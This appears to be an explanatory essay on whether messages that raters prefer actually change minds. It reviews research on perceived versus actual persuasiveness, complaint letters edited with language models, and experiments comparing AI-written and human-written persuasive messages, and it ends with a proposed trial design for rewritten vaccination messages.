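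- the win rate of every message, including the losers, and how often raters agreed
- every test the researchers ran, which ones they had planned, and where to find the plan and the anonymised data

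## Whether the preferred message changes more minds

A report with all of those details can show that readers prefer the rewrites. A health department that wants more people to get vaccinated also needs to know whether the preferred messages change more minds. Communication researchers have argued about this for years, mostly over ratings of single messages rather than choices between two. The answer seems to depend heavily on how different the messages are.

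### How often ratings pick the better message

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages with data on both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message people rated as more persuasive was also more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. He also found that, across 35 studies, the average correlation between how messages ranked by rating and how they ranked by actual effect was -0.05, or effectively zero.

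With 151 pairs, the 95% interval around the 58% figure runs from about 50% to 66%. Ratings could therefore be no better than chance at picking the more persuasive message, or they could pick it nearly two times in three.

Studies also measure actual persuasiveness imprecisely, which makes ratings look less accurate than they are. The median study in O'Keefe and Hoeken's reanalysis had 161 participants. If half of them read each message and the true difference between the messages is 0.2 standard deviations, the better message comes out ahead in 90% of such studies. If the true difference is only 0.05 standard deviations, it comes out ahead in 62%. Ratings that always identified the better message would then disagree with 38% of the studies, and a reviewer would count each disagreement as an error in the ratings.

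### Forecasting what moves other people

People are also bad at predicting which messages will persuade others. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested this in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), using 172 messages about 21 political issues. They first measured each message's effect by randomly assigning 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or none, then asking everyone's opinion on the issues. Next, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted the effects. Both groups did barely better than chance, and neither long experience nor expertise on an issue helped much.

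The measured effects were uncertain because the experiment averaged fewer than 400 observations per message. This uncertainty makes any forecaster look less accurate unless the analysis accounts for it. Even so, the result gives a communications officer little reason to trust instinct when picking the best of ten rewrites. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners had been directly involved in developing messages.

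The result applies less directly to preference surveys that ask which message is more convincing "to you", because those raters only report their own reaction, while forecasters have to predict how a message will change other people's opinions. It applies more directly to surveys that ask which message would convince most people, since members of the public overestimated how much the messages would move others.

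Forecasts can be more accurate than this. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their predictions correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. All three groups overestimated the effects. The correlation is based on only seven messages, so it is much less certain than one might expect with 1,034 forecasters.

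### What a correlation across people shows

Defenders of ratings instead cite correlations between ratings of messages and people's attitudes or behavior. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results on attitudes and found an average correlation of 0.41, after correcting for measurement error. Seth Noar and colleagues later combined six studies that followed people after they rated antismoking messages. Higher ratings correlated with stronger intentions to quit (0.26) and with more quitting (0.20).

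Noar, Joseph Cappella and others published replies to O'Keefe's 2018 review. Cappella defended ratings of perceived effectiveness as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke cited evidence that public health campaigns had worked in the real world. *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages* describes how to test messages with these ratings and reviews the evidence for their validity.

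O'Keefe replied that the correlations were calculated across people, but choosing a message requires comparing messages. He illustrated this with invented scores for three messages, each read by four people.

| Message | Perceived persuasiveness | Actual persuasiveness | Average perceived | Average actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 65 |
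| C | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 63 | 67 |

Across the twelve readers, the correlation between the two scores is 0.96. But the ratings rank the three messages in reverse order of effectiveness, so a department that chose message A for its high ratings would get the least effective one.

The correlation is so high because readers of the same message differ far more than the messages do. A correlation is the covariance of two scores, or how far they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here both parts split into a contribution from differences between readers of the same message and a contribution from differences between the messages' averages:

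r = (125 - 2.67) / (125 + 2.67) ≈ 0.96

The readers contribute 125 to both the numerator and the denominator of the correlation. The messages contribute 2.67 to the denominator and −2.67 to the numerator, because messages with higher average ratings have smaller average effects. Reversing the order of the messages' effects would make that −2.67 positive and raise the correlation from 0.96 to 1, so the correlation hardly depends on whether the ratings rank the messages correctly. O'Keefe acknowledged making the same mistake in his 2018 review, where he treated a strong correlation in the combined data as evidence that ratings could rank messages.

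O'Keefe also suggested why ratings and later behaviour might be correlated even if a message has no effect. Smokers who have already set a date to quit find antismoking advertisements convincing and then quit, while committed smokers find the same advertisements stupid and keep smoking. The ratings predict who will quit because they reflect how ready each person already was. In line with this, people who had received the HPV vaccine rated messages promoting it more favourably than people who had not. A pairwise choice avoids part of this problem, since a rater's enthusiasm for vaccines raises their opinion of both texts.

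O'Keefe's example proves that ratings can rank messages wrongly despite a high correlation, but not that they usually do. If people change their minds because they find a message convincing, a message that more people find convincing should change more minds. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* tested this causal direction on two data sets about messages that appeal to fear, with 202 and 204 participants. A model in which perceived effectiveness influences actual effectiveness fitted the data better than the reverse model. But the researchers measured both at the same time, so participants' readiness to change could have influenced both.

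### A trial of advertisements against vaping

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, had people rate how persuasive political advertisements were. This measure is still disputed, but the researchers defend it, mainly because of a trial by Ma and colleagues.

That trial followed 1,514 American teenagers who vaped or were open to vaping. At three weekly visits, they watched government advertisements about the health harms of vaping, government advertisements about addiction, or neutral videos about vaping. They rated how what they saw affected them, such as how much it discouraged them from vaping. They also rated the advertisement itself, such as whether it was convincing or grabbed their attention. A week after the last viewing, the researchers measured how open the teenagers were to vaping.

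| Comparison | Lead in ratings of effect | Lead in ratings of the advertisement | Reduction in openness to vaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government advertisements and neutral videos | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Health-harm and addiction advertisements | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.05, not significant |

The figures are in standard deviations, and the ratings come from the first visit. In the first row, the more effective material also got higher ratings. But the neutral videos showed black text on a white screen while a narrator read facts about topics such as how farmers grow tobacco for nicotine, and almost any measure should rank a professional campaign above that. The second row is closer to a choice between an original and a rewrite. Teenagers clearly rated the advertisements about health harms higher, but the trial's results don't show whether those advertisements worked better.

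The wording of the rating questions also mattered. Ratings of the effect statistically accounted for all of the advertisements' influence on openness to vaping, while ratings of the advertisement itself accounted for 17%. Gullison and Fu's question about which vaccine message was more convincing is closer to a rating of the message itself, so a survey might do better to ask which message makes people more willing to get vaccinated. However, the vaping analysis adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender but not for how open each teenager was to vaping before the first advertisement. The questions about effect may have been better only at identifying teenagers who were already unlikely to vape.

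### Political arguments judged in pairs

The best evidence in favour of pairwise choices comes from *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021), which studied British political arguments about twelve policies, including a sugar tax, fracking and a third runway at Heathrow. Blumenau and Lauderdale prepared one argument for and one against each policy in each of 14 kinds of rhetoric, such as appeals to expertise, metaphors and personal attacks, for a total of 336 arguments. They adapted some from speeches in Parliament and wrote the others in a similar style.

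In June 2019, 3,317 members of YouGov's British panel each compared pairs of arguments on four policies, making 13,268 comparisons in total. In half of these, the two arguments took opposite sides. Respondents chose the argument they found more persuasive or answered "about the same", an answer they gave 28% of the time. Each argument appeared in about 79 comparisons, and the researchers estimated its strength with a version of the Bradley-Terry model.

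Appeals to expertise did best on average, and personal attacks and metaphors did worst. But persuasiveness varied much more among arguments of the same kind than between the averages for each kind. Comparisons with other countries, for example, were among both the strongest and the weakest arguments. The researchers also tested seven other features, including readability, emotional language and length. Only length had a clear effect, with longer arguments doing somewhat better.

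Arguments also ranked similarly whether they were compared with arguments on their own side or the other side, with a correlation of 0.81. Their strength was generally similar among respondents of different ages, education levels and past votes. This suggests respondents were judging the arguments and not just voting for the policies they liked.

In February 2020 the researchers tested whether the winning arguments changed opinions. They recruited 6,600 new respondents and asked each about two policies. For each policy, respondents read one paragraph in favour and one against, then said whether they were for it, against it or not sure. Some read the three strongest arguments in favour and the three weakest against, and others read the reverse. Because stronger arguments tended to be longer, the researchers randomly shortened some paragraphs to two arguments, and the results held after they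 adjusted for length.

Support was higher on all twelve policies when the stronger arguments were in favour, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was 19 percentage points, for the sugar tax (95% interval 13 to 24), and five other policies had differences above 10 points. The differences tended to be larger for policies where the first survey had found a larger gap between the strong and weak arguments. The published t value of 4.4 for this relationship corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 across the twelve policies.

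These are changes in stated attitudes, measured in people who had not taken part in the original comparisons. But the 19 points come from changing both paragraphs. If each paragraph contributed equally, replacing the three weakest arguments for a sugar tax with the three strongest would raise support by 9 or 10 points. Slightly improving one argument would presumably raise it much less.

### Why similar messages are hard to rank

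The same modest relationship between perceived and actual persuasiveness could produce both O'Keefe's 58% and the result of a test in which the preferred arguments won on all twelve policies, although the two seem to conflict.

Suppose that perceived and actual persuasiveness each follow a bell curve across messages, with a correlation of ρ between them. If someone draws two messages at random, the chance that the one with the higher perceived persuasiveness is also the more effective one is

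1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.25 gives 58%, the figure in O'Keefe's review.

For each side of each policy, Blumenau and Lauderdale took the top three and the bottom three of 14 arguments rather than drawing them at random. On average, the two groups would be about 2.5 standard deviations apart in perceived persuasiveness, compared with 1.1 for two random arguments. Averaging three arguments and changing both sides of the debate also reduces the influence of chance. The table shows how often the preferred option would be the more effective one.

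| What the test compares | If ρ = 0.25 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages 0.3 standard deviations apart in perceived persuasiveness | 52% | 55% |
| Two messages drawn at random | 58% | 67% |
| Top three for and bottom three against, versus the reverse | 87% | 99% |

With a success rate of 87% per policy, all twelve policies would come out right about one time in five. So Blumenau and Lauderdale's result could have occurred even with the lower correlation, although it is more likely with a higher one.

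A rewrite usually belongs in the first row, because it keeps most of the original's facts and requests. The calculation assumes that whatever raters miss about one text's effect is unrelated to what they miss about the other's. An original and its rewrite have much of this in common, so the preferred version may be the more persuasive one more often than 52% or 55% of the time. But a department gains less from choosing correctly when the two versions are more alike.

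*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports two pretests from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which people rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on separate groups. All four raised people's intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. One that appealed to reciprocity looked better at first, but its advantage was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions.

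Preference surveys should therefore be better for eliminating bad drafts than for choosing between good ones. A department with thirty drafts could reasonably use a survey to drop the ten weakest, but it would have much less reason to trust the result when a rewrite narrowly beats a tweet that already works.

### Asking about attitudes and intentions instead

A pretest can also measure persuasion directly, by showing different messages to separate groups and asking about attitudes or intentions afterwards. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared such measures with behaviour in 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, report that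 in these studies the message that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%), and the one that did better on intentions did so in 102 of 109 (94%).

Both figures are far above the 58% for ratings, but they may be too high. O'Keefe compared outcomes within the same study. If the same people supplied both measures, and one group happened to include more people who already wanted the vaccine, that group would score higher on both intentions and behaviour regardless of its message. A department that pretests a message on an online panel and then sends it to other people doesn't have this source of agreement between the two measures.

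There is little evidence on that situation. Tappin and Hewitt found only one public health study that tested the same messages in a survey and in the field. It compared four text messages about COVID-19 vaccination, with and without a video and with and without wording that encouraged recipients to think of the vaccine as theirs. Messages with a video did better on vaccination intentions in the survey, but messages with the ownership wording did better on actual vaccinations in the field. A researcher using the survey to find a general rule would therefore have wrongly recommended videos. However, the message with both features came first in the survey and was close to the best in the field, so choosing the survey's winner would have worked well. Both conclusions are uncertain because the study had only four messages and large margins of error. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess for the correlation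 between survey and field effects is 0.5, but they also consider values from 0.1 to 0.9.

Measuring attitudes or intentions takes many more people if the aim is to prove that one message is better. From earlier studies, mostly about COVID-19, Tappin and Hewitt estimate that an average message moves these outcomes by 0.10 standard deviations compared with no message. They estimate that the effects of different messages have a standard deviation of 0.04. Two messages drawn at random would then differ by about 0.045. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a survey needs

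2 × (2.8 / 0.045)² ≈ 7,700

people per message. At Tappin and Hewitt's price of $0.75 per respondent, comparing two messages would cost more than $11,500.

A department that only wants to choose the better message needs far fewer respondents. Under the same assumptions, a survey that divides 900 people equally between two messages and a control group would rank the better message first about 70% of the time. The respondents would cost $675. Tappin and Hewitt estimate that this kind of pretest is likely to pay for itself in a campaign with a typical budget of $105,000, and that larger campaigns gain more. Political campaigns already run such tests, and *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on a large archive of them.

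### A direct test with health messages

*Testing the effects of segmented crowdsource-selected messages to improve intentions* (King, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of whether preferred health messages work better. In an earlier study, the researchers had shown people pairs of messages about colorectal cancer screening and asked which was better. Participants made more than 60,000 choices and wrote new messages, some of which the researchers added to the pool, expanding it from 68 to 93. King and colleagues write that nobody had directly tested whether the top-ranked messages from this kind of survey are more effective in a randomized trial.

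The protocol, published in January 2026, calls for 2,000 Black and white Americans aged 45 to 74, divided into five groups. The first group sees seven messages that ranked highly overall. The second sees messages that Black raters preferred, and the third sees messages that white raters preferred. The fourth sees messages from the middle of the ranking, and the fifth sees none. Participants then say how likely they are to follow the screening recommendations.

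The comparison between high-ranked and middle-ranked messages matters most for preference surveys. The researchers left out low-ranked messages because no health department would deliberately send them. This makes the trial more realistic than comparing the highest-ranked messages with the lowest, but it also makes a difference harder to detect. With about 400 people in each group, the preferred messages would have to be better by about 0.2 standard deviations for an 80% chance of a significant result. That is twice Tappin and Hewitt's estimate of the effect of an average message compared with no message. Reading seven messages may have a larger effect than reading one, but even if the result is not significant, the preferred messages could still have a small advantage.

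## What studies of attitudes, decisions and donations find

King and colleagues' trial compares preferred messages with less preferred ones, not originals with rewrites. The closest real-world test of rewriting looked at complaints about banks, debt collectors and credit bureaus. Company employees read the complaints and decided whether to give the customer something, so the test measured decisions rather than opinions about the text.

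### Complaints to financial companies

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards consumers' complaints to the companies they are about. A company usually answers within 15 days, and it records whether it gave the customer money, another remedy such as a change to the account's terms, or only an explanation. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 and counted both money and other remedies as relief.

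Nobody had recorded which customers used a language model, so the researchers used a commercial AI detector that scores each text from 0 to 100. They labelled complaints scoring at least 99 "likely AI" and those scoring 5 or less "likely human", and compared only these two groups. The likely-AI share rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024. Since hardly anyone could have used such a model before the release, the detector evidently labels few human complaints as AI.

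The detector misses more of the AI-edited complaints. An earlier version of the paper, Shin, Kim and Shin (2025), *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, describes a test in which ChatGPT edited 100 older complaints. At least a quarter of the edited versions scored below 96, too low for the likely-AI group. The detector also can't show whether ChatGPT polished a customer's draft or wrote the whole complaint, so the field data include both kinds.

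Across 244,407 complaints after ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief in 49.3% of those likely written with AI and 39.9% of those likely written without it. The paper's main estimate, based on the same complaints, is that using a model raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 8.9).

### How the researchers estimated the effect

The raw gap of 9.4 points could exist even if the models didn't help, because people who use ChatGPT may have better cases or be more persistent. Random assignment would solve this problem, but the researchers couldn't control who used a model, so they used instrumental variables instead. An instrument is something that makes people more likely to use a model but doesn't affect relief in any other way.

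Suppose 10% of customers in well-connected towns use a model, nobody in badly connected towns does, and companies grant relief 0.7 points more often in the connected towns. If the connection matters only because it lets people use models, the effect on those who use one is

0.7 / 0.10 = 7 points

The division also magnifies errors. If good connections raised relief by 0.35 points other than through the models, the models' true effect would be half the estimate.

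Shin and colleagues used two instruments, both measured by zip code before ChatGPT existed: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. In the first of two steps, the researchers predicted each customer's chance of using a model from the instruments and other information, such as local income and education and the type of complaint. The residual, which is the gap between this prediction and what the customer did, reflects unrecorded traits that made the customer more or less likely to use a model.

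In the second step, Shin and colleagues predicted whether customers would get relief, based on model use, the residual and the other information. They also included 384 numbers representing the meaning of each complaint, to separate what customers wrote from how they wrote it. A higher residual went with a lower chance of relief. They conclude that people who used models would otherwise have done worse than average, so models may help those who struggle to make their case.

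The method requires that the instruments predict model use and affect relief only through it. Both instruments predicted model use. To check the second condition, the researchers examined 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, when models could not have affected relief. Neither instrument significantly predicted relief in those complaints.

This check is weaker than it looks. The published figures imply that about 4% of the later complaints were likely AI. The first step's estimates put that share a little over 1 point higher in a zip code where everyone speaks another language at home than in one where nobody does. If each use of a model adds 6.9 points, relief would differ by only about 0.09 points between the two. The data from before ChatGPT can't rule out a direct difference of 1.5 points, more than ten times as large.

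The estimate also depends on how the analysis is done. It was 10.3 points in the 2025 version, which did not adjust for the complaints' meaning. Comparing complaints within each of the 200 companies that received the most complaints reduced it to roughly 4 points, while calculating the residual another way raised it to almost 30.

The researchers also compared zip codes that had at least one likely-AI complaint with those that had none. After ChatGPT's release, relief rose by 5.7 points more in the first group. If each use of a model adds 6.9 points, models would have had to write more than four in five complaints in those zip codes to produce that difference, but they wrote only about one in 25 in the whole sample. Something else must have changed there too. AI-assisted complaints clearly did better, and using a model probably helped, but the true effect could lie well outside the interval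 from 4.9 to 8.9 points.

### Experiments with edited complaints

Experiments avoid these problems because the researcher decides who reads an edited text. Shin and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,010 people from Prolific. Participants imagined handling complaints at a financial company and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. They did not know which complaints ChatGPT had edited.

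Participants never saw two versions of the same complaint, unlike raters in a pairwise preference test. In the first two experiments, each person read five complaints about different matters. The researchers compared ratings of each original complaint with other people's ratings of its edited version, adjusting for how generously each person rated.

| Raters | Originals | What ChatGPT improved | Rise in likelihood of offering money |
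|---|---|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | 20 | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 303 graduates who had worked in finance | The same 20 | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| 406 people who had worked in finance | A new set of 50 | Clarity, at similar length | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

An earlier pilot gives some reason to trust these hypothetical decisions. Its 216 participants rated 108 real complaints from before ChatGPT's release, half of which had won money from the companies. The successful complaints received an average rating of 4.75 and the others 4.20, so the participants' judgements partly matched the companies' decisions.

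The edited complaints were longer than the originals in the first two experiments and about the same length on average in the third. Length may not explain why the effect fell from 0.31 to 0.17, because the third experiment also used different complaints and only one kind of edit. In the first experiment, edits for clarity alone raised the rating by 0.26, which is closer to 0.17. The difference between 0.31 and 0.17 is also small enough to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.11. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to give ChatGPT the same complaints and the same instruction with and without a word limit, then assign raters at random to the two sets of edits.

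The edits improved people's opinion of the writing far more than they changed decisions. In another pilot, 490 people rated the same 20 originals and their edited versions, again from 1 to 7. Average clarity rose from 4.74 to about 5.8 and professionalism from 4.16 to about 5.9, but the likelihood of offering money rose by only 0.3. A survey asking which version was better written would probably have favored ChatGPT by a wide margin without showing how small the effect on decisions was.

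Asking about the writing may change the decisions. In a near-copy of the first experiment, reported in the 2025 version, 210 people also rated each complaint's clarity, coherence and professionalism after deciding about money. The effect of editing was 0.74, more than twice as large as in the first experiment. In another experiment, the researchers told 400 people who had worked in finance to make clarity or professionalism their main criterion, and the effect was 1.01. These were separate samples, so the comparison isn't randomised, but it is still a good reason to keep questions about style out of any survey that measures decisions.

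These experiments are good evidence that editing can help a complaint, but weaker evidence that it can help a vaccine message. Most consumers are not professional writers, so their drafts leave plenty of room for improvement, whereas an editor has usually already worked on a health department's tweet.

### New texts instead of rewrites

Most other studies compare a person's text with one a model wrote from scratch, so they show which writer did better but not what a model's editing adds.

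*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared appeals for real cancer charities written by GPT-4.5 and by people. In the first study, the model and the human writers received the same instructions for posts of up to 280 characters. The second study reused the model's posts and compared them with posts by new human writers, who had different instructions. Each participant saw six posts on one page, three of them by the model, and was not told who had written them. Participants rated each post's persuasiveness from 1 to 7 and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

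| | Rating, model | Rating, human | Share of bonus per post, model | Share of bonus per post, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study (658 people) | 5.09 | 4.84 | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Second study (642 people) | 4.81 | 4.46 | 13.3% | 10.5% |

Donations followed the ratings, and both differences in donations were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post. The human writers in the first study were students and researchers trained in behavioural science. Those in the second were members of the public competing for a $10 bonus. Length doesn't explain the model's lead in the first study, because its posts were slightly shorter, averaging 36 words against 38.7 for the human posts. In the second study, the human posts averaged only 30 words.

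The experiment shows how people divided their money, not whether the model's posts raised more of it, because everyone saw posts by both kinds of writer and a cent given to one charity could not go to another. Caffier and colleagues also point out that showing all six posts together may have led people to compare them directly. This made the task more like a preference survey than an ordinary social media feed.

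Of the model's three posts, one was written for no particular reader, one was tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to a different kind of reader. The three posts by people were divided the same way. The ratings were a poorer guide to the effect of tailoring. For the second study, the table averages the results for the model's and the human writers' posts.

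| Post | Average rating | Share of bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Not tailored | 4.67 | 11.1% |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.73 | 13.7% |
| Tailored to someone else | 4.50 | 11.0% |

In the second study, tailoring raised donations by 2.6 points, almost as much as having the model write the post, but hardly changed the ratings. Tailoring to the wrong reader lowered the ratings without lowering donations. Correct tailoring did not significantly increase donations in the first study, so the benefit may not be reliable. Even so, the second study's ratings alone would have given little reason to tailor the posts.

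### Effects on political attitudes

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), people rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read one message and rated their support again. A control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing. Comparing the other groups with the control group removes any change caused by answering twice.

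The researchers ran the experiments in late 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For the smoking ban, the model wrote 50 messages and members of the public wrote another 50, with a $100 prize for the most persuasive human writer. Another 300 people who favoured the ban each read five of the model's messages and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade. The researchers used the same conditions for a ban on assault weapons. The table shows how much more support rose in each condition than in the control group.

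| Message | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 3.62 points | 1.81 points |
| Written by a member of the public | 3.36 points | 2.35 points |
| Written by the model and picked by a person | 5.04 points | 2.35 points |

Model and human messages were about equally effective. For the smoking ban, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.60 points in favour of the human messages to 2.12 in favour of the model's. Readers nevertheless rated the writers of the model's messages as better informed, more logical and less angry, although about 94% assumed that a person had written what they read. A survey about how logical a message seems would therefore have favoured the model, even though its messages were about as persuasive as the human ones.

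The last row of the table is directly relevant to preference surveys because people chose which messages the participants read. Across both policies, the chosen messages moved support 0.94 points further than the others (-0.01 to 1.88), which is just short of statistical significance. This fits the view that people's choices contain some information about what will persuade others, but not much.

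*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the experiments on smoking and assault weapons. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with an interval from -0.05 to 0.09.

The results varied widely around this average, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Seven results came from single messages and five from conversations. Two measured only how effective people thought vaccine messages were. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations old.

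Hölbling and colleagues examined whether the model, the subject and people's ability to reply could explain why the results varied. With all three included, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, but the researchers warn that 12 results are too few for such an analysis. The meta-analysis is evidence against older models having a large, general advantage over people. A current model might do better, and the average doesn't show whether a person's message becomes more persuasive when a model edits it.

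### Conversations

The largest advantages for AI come from conversations, in which a model can answer questions and objections. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, talking to the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

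That result is weak evidence about rewriting a tweet. In related experiments on political attitudes, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while elite debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Much of its advantage apparently came from supplying more information, and a rewrite of the same length as the original has little room for more.

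*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### A design that would settle the question

To test whether rewriting makes messages more persuasive, a researcher could draw 100 messages at random from those that health departments have posted and have a model rewrite each one under a fixed procedure. Each participant would read only one text, randomly assigned from the originals, the rewrites or a set of unrelated texts. Participants would not be asked about style.

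Comparison with the unrelated text shows whether the messages work at all. If the originals raise willingness to get vaccinated by 2 points and the rewrites raise it by 3, rewriting has made the messages 50% more effective. If the originals have no effect, a department may need a different message rather than better wording.

The researcher would ask about attitudes in a separate survey a week before the message, just after it and a month later. The earlier answers make the comparison more precise, and the week's gap makes people less likely to treat the second question as a request to react to the message.

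The effect of rewriting is probably small. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, AI assistance moved opinions 1.41 points further, which is about 0.05 standard deviations if ratings have a standard deviation of 28. Suppose that is the average benefit, and that it varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 0.05. If people's earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with their later ones, adjusting for them removes 64% of the variance. The number of people per version, n, that gives an 80% chance of detecting the benefit then follows from

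2 × 0.36 / n + 0.05² / 100 = (0.05 / 2.8)²

The first term is the uncertainty from sampling people, and the second is the uncertainty from sampling messages. Solving for the sample size gives about 2,450 people for the originals and the same number for the rewrites, plus a control group.

A separate group of raters would compare the 100 pairs in an ordinary preference test. The researcher could then see whether the rewrites with the highest win rates also had the largest advantage in changing attitudes. Testing this relationship takes far more readers than estimating the average advantage. With 2,450 readers per version, only about 25 people read each text, and the random error in each pair's result is more than three times as large as the real variation between pairs. Even if win rates and real benefits correlated at 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.14, which is too small to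 distinguish from zero with 100 pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship, the study would need about 12,800 readers per version.

The delayed survey is also difficult because effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the benefit of a rewrite shrank in the same proportion, detecting it would take more than 40 times as many people. The donation effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months, when people made a new decision about giving.

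For a vaccination reminder, a better delayed outcome is whether the recipient gets the shot within a month. A health system that already sends reminders could randomly send each patient an original or a rewrite, then check its records to see who got vaccinated. If 10% of patients get the shot after receiving an original, detecting a rise to 11% takes about 14,700 patients per version. Patients don't have to answer a survey, so people who drop out or say what they think the researchers want to hear can't distort the result.
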